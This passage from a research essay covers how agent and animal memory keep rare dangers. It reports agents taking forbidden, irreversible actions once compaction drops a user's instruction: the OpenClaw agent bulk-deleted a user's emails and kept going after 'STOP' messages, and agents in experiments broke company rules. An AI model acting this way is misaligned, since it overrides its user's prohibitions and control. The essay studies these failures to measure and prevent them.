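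A warning about a child between parked cars would get a high importance score and perhaps a high emotional one. But both scores are capped at 1, which limits how much each can add to S. Confirmations can add more, but the system has few chances to confirm a danger that never recurs. It also forgets notes, including warnings, up to three times faster when they come from untrusted agents.

Designers could choose much larger weights, and the delivery robot shows how large they would have to be. If it works around the clock on half-hour trips and meets such a child once in 100,000 trips, the average time between encounters, T, is 50,000 hours. Assuming the encounters come at random and nothing else retrieves the note, the chance that the system forgets the warning before the robot next needs it is

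0.05^(S/T).

| Strength of the warning | Forgotten after | Chance that it is gone when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11.28 hours (as for notes used daily) | 34 hours | 99.9% |
| 1,000 hours | 125 days | 94% |
| 16,700 hours | 5.7 years | 37% |
| 50,000 hours | 17 years | 5% |
| Exempt from decay | Never | 0% |

A bigger importance bonus delays the loss of a warning, but the system can rule out losing it only by exempting it from decay. The published formula has no such exemption. Even a warning that lasts as long as the average gap between encounters has a 37% chance of disappearing before the next encounter, because some gaps are longer than average.

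### A drug allergy mentioned in passing

Drug allergies make a good test of agent memory, because a user may mention one in a single sentence and need the assistant to remember it much later. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 artificial conversations of 30 rounds each for *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* In each conversation, the user mentions two personal facts, such as a drug allergy, a daily medication or an emergency contact, in between requests for reminders and weather forecasts. At the end, the user asks a question that depends on one of those facts.

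Zhu and colleagues tested the model's cache rather than written notes. As a model reads a conversation, it computes a set of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) and keeps them in the cache so that it doesn't have to read the text again. The cache soon gets too big for a phone, which then has to discard part of it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that about a month of conversation takes up 5.7 gigabytes, more than a compressed version of the model itself.

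Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled 97% of the facts with the full cache. With the cache compressed to a fifth of its size, it recalled between 0% and 1% under each of five methods for choosing what to keep. These figures combine all the kinds of fact, so they don't include a separate rate for allergies.

Two of the five methods keep mainly recent material. Another, H2O, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, meaning those the model has drawn on most heavily so far. This is very close to frequency-based retention. The cache consisted of about 161 blocks, and the program could keep 32. It reserved about 25 of those for the beginning and the most recent part of the conversation, which left about seven for the highest-ranked blocks. H2O ranked the blocks containing the personal facts between 16th and 59th, above most of the conversation but too low to be kept. Recall rose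 to 43% when the program kept 40% of the cache, and to 96.5% when it kept 80%, but compression saves little memory at that level.

Compression looked much safer in earlier benchmarks, where the text already contained the final question when the program compressed it, so the program could keep whatever the question was about. A real assistant has to choose what to keep before the user asks the question. When Zhu and colleagues included the question in the text before compression, two of the methods recalled 83% and 87% of the facts.

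In another test, the same model extracted lasting facts from the conversation into a separate store, and the program showed it those facts again when the question came. Recall rose to 51%. Nothing in the store faded, so the remaining 49% were facts the model had failed to extract.

In 196 of 198 failures, the assistant asked the user for the fact it had forgotten, and it never made up a different drug. This makes the failure much less dangerous, as long as the user knows the answer. A larger or more confident model might behave differently. The conversations also followed templates, so real ones could be harder or easier.

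### Allergies in written patient records

Written memories also lose allergies, though other errors are more common. *MedGraph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 wrong answers from five memory systems that follow a patient over many conversations. In 18, the model had not received a safety fact it needed. In one case, a system called REMem left out a recorded allergy to the antibiotic co-trimoxazole when the patient asked about antibiotics. Far more often, in 108 cases, the model had received health information about somebody else, such as the patient's father.

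Those 18 cases are 12% of a sample of wrong answers, so they can't show how often the systems forget an allergy. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) gives a rate for one system, Letta, the successor to MemGPT, which correctly answered 60 of 87 safety-critical questions (69%) about five simulated patients. A wrong answer could mean that Letta had lost the fact or that it had failed to apply it.

*MedGraph* exempts safety facts from both decay and search. The system keeps a profile of every recorded allergy, dangerous drug combination, and history of surgery or bleeding. It sends the whole profile to the model with every question, and never shortens it or removes anything from it. The prompt therefore includes a patient's penicillin allergy even when the question mentions only a sinus infection.

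With OpenAI models, the full system answered 51.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 41.4% for the best of the five existing systems. The system also organises facts by person and date, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the profile. In a simplified version, removing the profile together with two other features lowered accuracy from 49.8% to 43.6%. The profile also depends on the system having recorded the allergy correctly, and a remembered warning can cause harm when it is applied to the wrong case. In *MemTrapBench* (2026), a model withheld epinephrine from a patient because of a warning about someone else.

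In all of these tests, a user told the system about the danger. None of them checks whether an agent remembers a danger from its own experience, such as a command that once nearly erased a customer's data. Such an event would be the closest equivalent of the robot's near miss, and its lesson may be harder to keep because no user states it in a sentence that a program could copy.

### The inbox that an agent emptied

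An agent can also forget a prohibition, which may not describe a danger. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

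Yue blames compaction, which replaces the older part of an agent's working text with a shorter summary when the text gets too long. By her own account, the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. Her screenshots show the agent's commands and her attempts to stop it, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Losing the original instruction doesn't by itself explain why the agent carried on after those messages.

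Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction can have this effect. They gave an agent a similar task and instruction, let it read emails until its working text passed 100,000 tokens, and then had a model summarise the text. In the next message, they told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions.

Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted at least one without permission in 30 sessions. It broke the rule in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it (37%).

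The sessions came from 20 random starting points, each with five versions of the follow-up message, so they probably count as fewer than 100 independent trials. But the difference is large, and the experiment recreates the failure Yue described.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the violations from 30 to 13. Some violations may have remained because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the summary changed a Yue-style task of suggesting emails to delete into one of deleting promotional and spam emails. This conflicted with the agent's rule against acting.

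### Which instructions survive a summary?

Wang and colleagues call such instructions side constraints, because they limit how an agent does a task without being part of its goal. An earlier version of the study, *Lost in Compaction*, called them session constraints. To measure the loss more widely, they inserted 15 constraints into long records of chats, tool use and online research, and had several programs compact the records. On average, the compacted text contained 17% of the constraints.

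In the tool-use records, the best programs kept about 90% of the constraints when the text was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer when it was 100,000. The programs were usually more likely to keep constraints near the end than those at the beginning. Adding "This is an important constraint" helped somewhat, raising the share that one program kept from 24% to 38%. Telling the summariser specifically to preserve constraints also helped, but in chats it still kept fewer than 40%.

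The programs kept constraints more often when the user repeated them, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Wang and colleagues also studied 126 constraints that software developers had written into real requests for coding agents. No program kept more than 28.6% of these. Most still did better with them than with the inserted constraints, apparently in part because the coding agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked. An instruction that comes up only once, early in a long session, is the least likely to be kept.

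The researchers' remedy is a protected store for instructions. A small language model reads each user message and copies any constraint it finds to a list. After compaction, the program adds the full list to the summary. The researchers measured obedience by asking the main model to choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint.

| Type of record | Constraints kept by the summary | Constraints kept by the list | Obeyed with summary only | Obeyed with summary and list |
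|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

With the summary alone, the model scored little above the 50% expected from guessing. The list worked far better than the fact store did in the allergy test, where the model extracted only half of the facts. The two tests used different models and prompts, so the comparison is loose. An instruction such as "for the rest of this session, don't send anything" may also be easier to recognise as worth keeping than a passing remark about a rash.

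The shares in the second column are lower than the overall average of 17%, presumably because they leave out GPT-5.4-mini. This commercial model kept up to 98% of the constraints in one setting and 6.7% in another.

### Pinning a rule outside the summary

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test on seven models with nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, a user asked the agent for something a rule forbade. A program then checked the agent's action directly, for example by reading the recipient's address.

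No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rules. The 30% is an average of widely differing rates, as these results from 27 runs per entry show.

| Model | Violations with no rule | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
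| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction than with no rule. With 27 runs in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

The models broke the rule only when the summary had dropped it, and then in 38% of runs. Those figures include runs in which Chen tried to make the summary lose the rule. In a separate check of 81 compacted runs, three other models judged which summaries had kept the rule. The results were almost the same, with no violations in the 18 runs that kept it and violations in 40% of the 63 runs that did not. With only 18 runs, a true violation rate of up to about 15% could still produce none. One of the three judges also classed every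 summary as having dropped the rule, which made its judgments useless.

A small experiment on GLM-5.1 gives better evidence of cause. The model broke no rules when it had the full text, so the text's length doesn't explain the violations. Violations rose to 60% when Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, and fell to zero when he put it back. GLM's good result in the table also depended on its own summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in 53% of runs.

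The share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23% as the length limit fell from 300 words to 15. Repeated compaction added to the loss, and violations reached 78% after four rounds. A simple method that always kept the oldest message had no violations, but in these tests the oldest message contained the rule, so the method would not help with a rule that a user adds halfway through.

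Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps the exact wording of each rule outside the summary and reinserts it after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and pinning added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full text. Pinning works only for rules that a program can quote, so it can't protect an understanding that nobody has put into words.

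Wang and colleagues warn that keeping a rule pinned in the text doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The agent in the inbox experiment deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though the latest message repeated the instruction. For an action that the user can't undo, a safety filter offers better protection. For example, an email program that refuses to delete anything until the user presses a button works even if the agent forgets to ask.

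### Prohibitions held in the weights

Compaction doesn't change a model's weights, so prohibitions learned in training survive it better. In Chen's tests, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models tend to observe anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Further training could still weaken those prohibitions. Hu and colleagues warn that knowledge in the weights remains vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting as a model keeps learning, and is hard to correct without side effects. Chen did no further training, so he didn't test whether the prohibitions would outlast it. Developers could adapt the safeguard that worked for the racing agent by keeping examples of forbidden requests and correct refusals, and including a fixed share of them in every later batch. The racing result is encouraging,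 but it comes from a much smaller network with a very different task. A developer who tries this with a language model should measure how often it refuses the same forbidden requests before and after each round of training.

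## How do animals and people remember rare dangers?

Animals and people remember rare dangers mainly by storing them more strongly when they happen. Ordinary human memory favors frequent and recent events, as many artificial memories do, but pain, nausea or fright can make the memory of a single event last for years. This protects only individuals who have already experienced the danger. People who rely on their own experience and have never met the danger often behave as if it couldn't happen.

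### Ordinary memory follows use

The classic evidence on ordinary memory comes from Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*. They examined three records of what people come across: New York Times headlines, parents' speech to children, and e-mail. A word or sender was more likely to turn up again if it had appeared often in the recent past, and less likely the longer it had been absent. The chance fell steeply at first and then more slowly. Memory experiments had already found that recall depends on practice and delay in the same way. Anderson and Schooler argue that human memory works this way because it is adapted to these patterns.

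Anderson's later models of memory give each item a strength of

Σ t_j^(−d),

where t_j is the time since the person's j-th encounter with the item and d is usually 0.5. With time in days, a ramp that someone has used every day for a year has a strength of about 37. A single near miss a year ago has a strength of 0.05, about 700 times less. Still, this curve falls much more slowly than the one in MemoryBank. A memory that nobody has used for 100 days keeps a tenth of the strength it had after one day.

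In Anderson's wider theory, whether to search for a memory also depends on its value. The search makes sense as long as the chance of needing the memory, multiplied by the gain from finding it, exceeds the effort of searching. Headlines and e-mails can be used to estimate only the chance of needing it.

### Learning from one bad experience

In fear conditioning, an experimenter plays a tone to a rat and then gives it a mild electric shock through the floor. The rat soon freezes at the tone alone, sometimes after a single pairing. A related test, inhibitory avoidance, relies on rats' preference for dark places. A rat steps from a lit compartment into a dark one and gets a single shock there. When the experimenter puts it back in the lit compartment the next day, it waits much longer before stepping through, or stays where it is.

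Animals can learn to avoid a taste even when the harm comes much later. A rat that falls ill an hour or more after drinking something with a new flavour will often avoid that flavour from then on. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. Rats that became ill went on to avoid the flavour but not the light and noise, while rats that received shocks did the opposite.

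Rats readily link nausea to tastes, and pain to sights and sounds, but they don't connect every unusual event with the harm that follows. A rat that heard an unusual sound while drinking something that later made it sick would probably still avoid the drink rather than the sound. A coverage rule or a novelty detector has no built-in tendency to link particular kinds of events to particular kinds of harm.

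### What stress hormones do

One shock can leave a lasting memory partly because the body's stress response strengthens it. James McGaugh, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues studied this by giving animals drugs after training. In a typical experiment, a rat gets one shock in the dark compartment and an injection of adrenaline immediately afterwards. The next day, a rat given a moderate dose avoids the compartment more than a rat given salt water. The injection came after the shock, so it can't have changed how the shock felt. An injection a few hours later has little effect, so the adrenaline seems to act while the brain is still storing the memory.

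Adrenaline's effect on memory depends on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Adrenaline in the blood leads to the release of noradrenaline, a related chemical, in the amygdala. When researchers blocked the amygdala's receptors for noradrenaline, adrenaline injections no longer improved memory.

Larry Cahill, McGaugh and two colleagues found a similar effect in people in 1994. Volunteers watched a slide show about a boy who goes with his mother to visit his father at work. In one version, a car hits the boy on the way and badly injures him. A week later, volunteers who had taken a placebo remembered the distressing part of that version best. Those who had taken propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, didn't remember that part better than the rest, but they remembered the uneventful version about as well as the placebo group did.

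A stress response could also mark near misses, which may not affect a robot's reward. A driver who stops a few centimetres from a child will probably feel a surge of adrenaline even though the child is unharmed.

### A separate store or a stronger trace?

Most of the evidence suggests that dangers leave stronger traces in the same circuits as other memories, rather than being kept in a separate store. In another experiment from 1994, Mark Packard, Cahill and McGaugh trained rats to find a platform in a pool, then injected a stimulant into the amygdala. The rats remembered the task better the next day, even when the researchers had temporarily shut down the amygdala before the test, so the improved memory must have been stored somewhere else.

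Clawson, Pickup and colleagues (2021), in *Causal role for sleep-dependent reactivation of learning-activated sensory ensembles*, traced part of a fear memory to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what an animal sees. They taught mice to associate a visual pattern with a shock. Neurons that responded to the pattern became active again while the mice slept, and using light to silence those neurons during that sleep disrupted the fear memory. The visual cortex also processes harmless sights, so this part of the memory shares its circuits with them.

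The amygdala probably stores part of the memory too. A rat that has learned to freeze at a tone paired with a shock can stop freezing after its amygdala is damaged, and many researchers think the link between tone and shock forms there. A brain may therefore keep a specialised link between a warning sign and an alarm, and store the details of the event in circuits that serve many other purposes. A protected store in a machine is different because it reserves space that routine experience can't overwrite.

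### A fast learner and a slow learner

Brains may have one memory system that learns quickly, centred on the hippocampus deep in the brain, and another that learns slowly, in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. James McClelland and two colleagues proposed this idea, called complementary learning systems theory, in 1995. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated it in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016).

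They explain the need for two systems with a lion at a watering hole. Someone who survives the lion should learn to avoid the place after that one encounter. The neocortex can't safely learn that fast because it learns general patterns through small changes to many shared connections. A change big enough to store the encounter at once could damage existing knowledge about less threatening animals, which is again the problem of catastrophic forgetting.

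The hippocampus avoids much of this interference by using few neurons for each experience. In one of its regions, the dentate gyrus, only about 0.5% to 1% of neurons are active at a time. Two random patterns that each use 1% of the neurons share only about 1% of their active neurons. Later, part of a pattern can reactivate the rest, so seeing the watering hole can bring back the memory of the lion.

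The hippocampus then helps train the neocortex through replay. During rest and sleep, it repeats sequences of activity from recent experiences, about 20 times faster than they happened. It can replay one event many times in a single sleep, interleaved with others, so the neocortex can learn about it gradually. Rats were worse at forming lasting memories when researchers disrupted the bursts of activity that carry replay. In mice, blocking the output of one hippocampal region after fear training reduced these bursts and weakened the memory.

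Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that replay can keep the neocortex from weighting events only by how often they happen. They imagine a child who has learned that dogs are friendly and then meets an aggressive one. If the child had met 1,000 friendly dogs and the neocortex learned from each encounter once, the aggressive dog would supply about 0.1% of its training. If the hippocampus replayed that encounter another 250 times and never replayed the others, the share would rise to about 20%. Surprise, reward, punishment and the usefulness of the information could all determine which memories get extra replay. Later events could also raise the priority of a memory that seemed unimportant at first.

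This reweighting is a hypothesis, and Kumaran and colleagues' direct evidence for biased replay mostly concerns rewards rather than dangers. They also warn that reweighting could go wrong, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, where repeated reactivation may let one terrible experience dominate.

Extra replay might matter most for dangers that contradict what an animal already knows. In one series of experiments, rats took several weeks to learn where in an arena to find each of six flavours of food. They then learned two new flavours and their locations from one exposure to each, and still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. An artificial network likewise learned quickly about a new bird that could fly, but it took much longer to learn about a bird that could swim and not fly, and needed reminders of familiar animals to avoid forgetting them. The aggressive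 dog resembles the second bird, because it conflicts with the child's other experience of dogs.

### Replaying the path to a shock

Rats can reactivate the memory of a dangerous place without going back to it. Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval*, gave rats mild foot shocks in one zone of a track. They later put the rats back on the track and recorded their place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire when a rat is in a particular location. The rats avoided the shock zone, yet the cells that represented it fired during short bursts of replay that followed the path from the rat's current position to that zone. Replay typically runs about 20 times faster than the original movement, so replaying a five-second walk would take a quarter of a second.

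Lipton's plain DQN got few reminders of the edge while avoiding it. The rats reactivated their memory of the danger as they avoided it, so avoidance didn't remove reminders entirely. A learning system could in principle rehearse the danger at such moments.

In Wu's experiment, the researchers recorded replay without blocking it, so the results don't prove that replay caused the avoidance. They also don't show that replay preserves the memory for months or years, because the rats may only have been recalling the danger to decide where to go. Replay could do both, but testing whether it preserves the memory would mean blocking it over a long period and checking whether the rats eventually returned to the shock zone.

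### When experience makes a danger seem unlikely

People who learn only from experience often choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half read descriptions with the exact chances. The rest could sample the outcomes by pressing two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. Every student faced three of the six choices below, so each percentage comes from 25 people. Each point was worth 2 cents.

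| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose as if it were unlikely, after reading | Chose as if it were unlikely, after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 36% | 56% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
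| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 52% | 80% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 36% | 88% |

The third choice most resembles a rare danger. On average, the gamble loses 3.2 points and the sure option loses 3. Among people who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled it. The two groups differed in the same direction on all six choices, by an average of 36 percentage points, although the difference on the second choice could be due to chance.

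Small samples explain much of this gap. People typically pressed the buttons only 15 times, or about seven times per button. In the fifth choice, 18 of 25 people never saw the win of 32. Across all the problems, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicts. This statistical effect doesn't require a faulty memory. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome, about 392 will see that outcome fewer than the expected two times, 285 exactly twice and 323 more often.

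People's choices were closely related to the outcomes they saw. In the third choice, all 12 people who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) took the gamble, much closer to the 36% among people who had read the odds. In the three choices with a rare win, people who saw the win at least as often as expected chose that option 58% of the time, compared with an average of 59% among people who read the odds.

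Sampling could account for nearly the whole gap in those figures, but they aren't conclusive, because the groups are small and some participants saw the rare outcome more often than its probability would predict. That could hide a real tendency to give it too little weight. Hertwig and colleagues also found a recency effect. The second half of each person's draws correctly predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is less likely than a common one to be among the latest draws, so it would lose influence even in a large sample.

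Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains why people respond differently to described and experienced risks. Barron and Ursino dispute this in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions: Beyond Sample Error* (2013).

Real dangers are much rarer than the outcomes in these gambles, so personal experience is even less informative about them. Hertwig and colleagues mention a childhood vaccine after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure. Parents who read the figure may worry more than the doctor, because people tend to give too much weight to rare outcomes described to them. Descriptions also let people learn about dangers they have never encountered. Bumblebees can't learn from descriptions, and they too seem to underestimate rare events when they look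 for food.

### When one event dominates memory

People tend to remember extreme events they have experienced more readily than the events' frequency warrants. Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch asked people to choose repeatedly between a sure gain of 20 points and an even chance of winning 40 or nothing, and between a sure loss of 20 and an even chance of losing 40 or nothing. After learning the outcomes from experience, people gambled more for gains than for losses, as if the best and worst results counted extra. In memory tests, they recalled those extremes more readily than equally frequent moderate results and overestimated how often the extremes had occurred. People with a stronger memory bias gave the extremes more weight in their choices.

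Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that this bias helps people who have time to think of only a few possible outcomes. In their model, the chance that a person thinks of outcome o is proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|,

where p(o) is the outcome's probability, u(o) is its value to the person, and ū is the value the person has come to expect. This is close to the expected-loss rule for ranking memories, applied to recall.

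Suppose a choice has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster a billion times as important as any other outcome. Someone who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster. Under Lieder's rule, the disaster is the first outcome to come to mind more than 99.8% of the time. To avoid exaggerating the risk too much, the model then weights each imagined outcome by 1/|u(o) − ū|. Prioritised replay corrects for its uneven sampling in a similar way.

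To test the model, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, people tended to overestimate the frequency of more extreme events by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46. The average estimate was about 160 times too high for murder, about ten times too high for suicide, and 4% too low for headaches.

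That survey is weaker evidence about memory than the experiments with points. Murder is very rare but gets far more news coverage than headaches, which are common. People who are unsure of a number may also guess towards the middle of the range, which would raise estimates for rare events and lower them for common ones. Ludvig and his colleagues avoided these problems by making extreme and moderate outcomes equally frequent, although the outcomes were points rather than threats to life.

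### How both findings can be true

People can underestimate dangers they haven't experienced and overestimate those they have. If 1,000 pedestrians each cross the road 10,000 times, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a frightening near miss at each crossing, about 905 of them will never have one. Those 905 have no memory of a near miss to strengthen, so if they judge by experience alone, they will treat the danger as nonexistent.

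The other 95 will have had at least one near miss in 10,000 crossings, so their own record already overstates the danger's frequency at least tenfold. If a near miss leaves as strong a memory trace as 10,000 ordinary crossings combined, it will also make up about half of what they recall about crossing roads. The average number of near misses across all 1,000 people matches the true rate, but almost nobody has an accurate personal record.

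Even people who have experienced a rare event still give more weight to recent outcomes, an effect called recency. In the button experiments, a rare loss cost at most 64 cents and probably caused little stress. The memory of a near miss with a car might resist recency much better, but none of these gambling studies tested that.

### What machines borrowed, and where the analogy fails

Kumaran says in R&D World that complementary learning systems theory inspired parts of the DeepMind networks that learned to play Atari games, and he compares their replay buffer to the hippocampus. But experience replay is older than the theory. Long-Ji Lin described it for reinforcement learning in 1992.

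Several later designs drew more directly on animal memory. Schaul and colleagues supported prioritised replay by citing evidence that rodents replay rewarding and surprising experiences more often. Fernandes and colleagues based their episodic memory for rare situations on complementary learning systems. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* uses a fear signal inspired by the development of the amygdala.

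An ordinary replay buffer resembles the hippocampus only loosely, because the agent doesn't consult it when choosing an action. When the agent sees a gap between parked cars, it can't recall the record of the child the way an animal at the watering hole recalls the lion. Episodic memories that agents search while they act resemble the hippocampus more closely.

Animals also have built-in signals that machines lack. Pain, nausea and the stress response mark many harmful events without anyone having to define them, and rats tend to link illness with taste, which narrows down the likely cause. Engineers have to give machines a substitute, such as a catastrophe detector.

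An animal learns only from the dangers it survives, and most animals can pass on little of what they learned. Machines have a large advantage here, because a robot's record of a fatal collision can outlast the robot, and engineers can copy it to the rest of the fleet.

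## What does it cost to protect rare dangers in memory?

Protecting a rare danger in memory takes almost no storage, but it can distort how an agent judges risk. The agent may overestimate the danger or keep avoiding a place long after the danger has passed. In language-model agents, stored notes can also cause harm.

### Correcting an exaggerated risk

A model that trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, as the fear model did, behaves as if danger were as common as safety. Engineers can correct its output if they know the base rate of danger. The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9.

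By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger in a situation x are

P(danger | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | danger) / P(x | safe)] × [P(danger) / P(safe)].

The first factor on the right is how much more often x turns up among dangerous cases than among safe ones. The second is the odds of danger before anyone looks at x. Adding dangerous examples to the training data changes only the second factor. In half-and-half training it is 1, and on the street it is f / (1 − f), where f is the base rate. Turning round the earlier formula for a safety critic's inflated odds therefore gives

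true odds = model's odds × f / (1 − f).

If the model outputs 0.9 and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the true odds are 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009. The true risk is about 0.9%, a hundredth of the model's output.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a general version for any two base rates. The proof assumes that only the base rate differs between training and the street, so the dangerous examples in training must look like the real ones.

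Medical data match the formula well. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues built models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant (*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, 2022). Their training data contained 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so balancing the two should multiply the predicted odds of malignancy by about 4.2. On new patients, the balanced models overstated the odds by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5, depending on the balancing method. A woman with a 20% risk would have received an estimate of about 50%.

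Balancing did not make the models better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones. Models trained on the original data caught about 30% of the cancers with a cutoff of 50%. Lowering the cutoff to 19% raised that to roughly 70%, about as much as balancing did. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that rarity is not a problem in itself. But they trained each model once, on a fixed collection that always included the cancers. A robot that keeps learning can lose its records of dangerous events, so there is still a reason to rehearse them, provided that engineers correct the resulting probabilities.

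The correction doesn't always change the decision. By Elkan's reasoning, the robot should brake when the risk exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger).

If an unnecessary stop costs 10 cents and a collision costs $5 million, the robot should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 50 million, so it should brake at 0.9% just as it would at 90%. The difference between those two risks can matter when the cautious action is also dangerous. If swerving into the road carries a 5% chance of hitting a cyclist equally hard, it could be worth it to avoid a 90% risk of hitting a child, but not a 0.9% risk.

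Engineers can also recalibrate a model by fitting a curve that converts its outputs into the frequencies observed in separate data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested this on five public datasets. Calibration error is the gap between predicted and actual frequencies. In models trained on synthetic rare examples, made by interpolating between real ones, recalibration reduced the average error from 0.061 to 0.021. The base-rate formula did not correct these models, because synthetic examples change what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are, and simulated children could do the same.

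The usual recalibration method, Platt's scaling, also needs an adjustment. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that the method can't fully correct even a perfect model trained on artificially balanced data. The true correction subtracts a constant from the logarithm of the odds, while Platt's scaling starts from the raw probability. Using the logarithm of the odds as its input solves this.

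A robot with one near miss in 100,000 trips has no other dangerous events to recalibrate on. The correction formula needs only the base rate, but one event leaves that rate uncertain by a factor of about 200, so the corrected risk is just as uncertain.

### The hot stove effect

A learner that avoids an option after one bad outcome never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate of that option. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001. The name refers to Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either.

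Suppose 1,000 robots each try a shortcut that saves a minute on 60% of trips and adds a minute on the other 40%, for an average saving of 12 seconds per trip. Each robot uses the shortcut until its total time saved falls below zero, then returns to the old route permanently. About 400 robots give up after the first trip, and eventually about two-thirds of the fleet avoids the route that is faster on average.

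The opposite mistake, overrating a bad shortcut, corrects itself. If the shortcut loses a minute on 60% of trips, some robots will start with a lucky run, but they will keep using it and eventually learn that it usually loses time. Forgetting can also correct an unfairly bad impression, since a robot that no longer remembers its bad trip will try the shortcut again. Protecting the memory of that trip prevents this correction.

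Pooling results would help here. After one trip each, the 1,000 robots would together have saved about 200 minutes, and the fleet would almost certainly keep the shortcut. But if the first robot to have a bad trip immediately warned all the others, they would not collect the remaining results.

Such caution is still right when the loss is irreversible and the possible gain is small. Suppose a route past parked cars saves 10 cents a trip, and hitting a child costs $5 million. The route pays only if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 50 million. By the 3/p rule, the fleet would need 150 million trips without a collision to show that with 95% confidence. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the robots would hit about 1,500 children in those trips. They would save at most $15 million, the cost of three collisions.

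The fleet should look for evidence it can gather without taking the risk. Robots could count children from the other side of the street, and engineers could test the brakes with dummies. Ma and colleagues point out that driving records contain only the outcomes of actions the car took. They suggest using simulation and controlled experiments to learn about the actions it didn't take, and stating the assumptions openly.

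### Learning too much from too few failures

The 30 records of the robot's near miss might all show the same red van. A network can then get every one right by recognising the van. It may stop for every red van and fail to detect a child beside a blue one. Setting aside ten of the records as a test wouldn't reveal the problem, because they show the same van. Engineers would need to test the network on records from a separate encounter, which they don't have after only one near miss.

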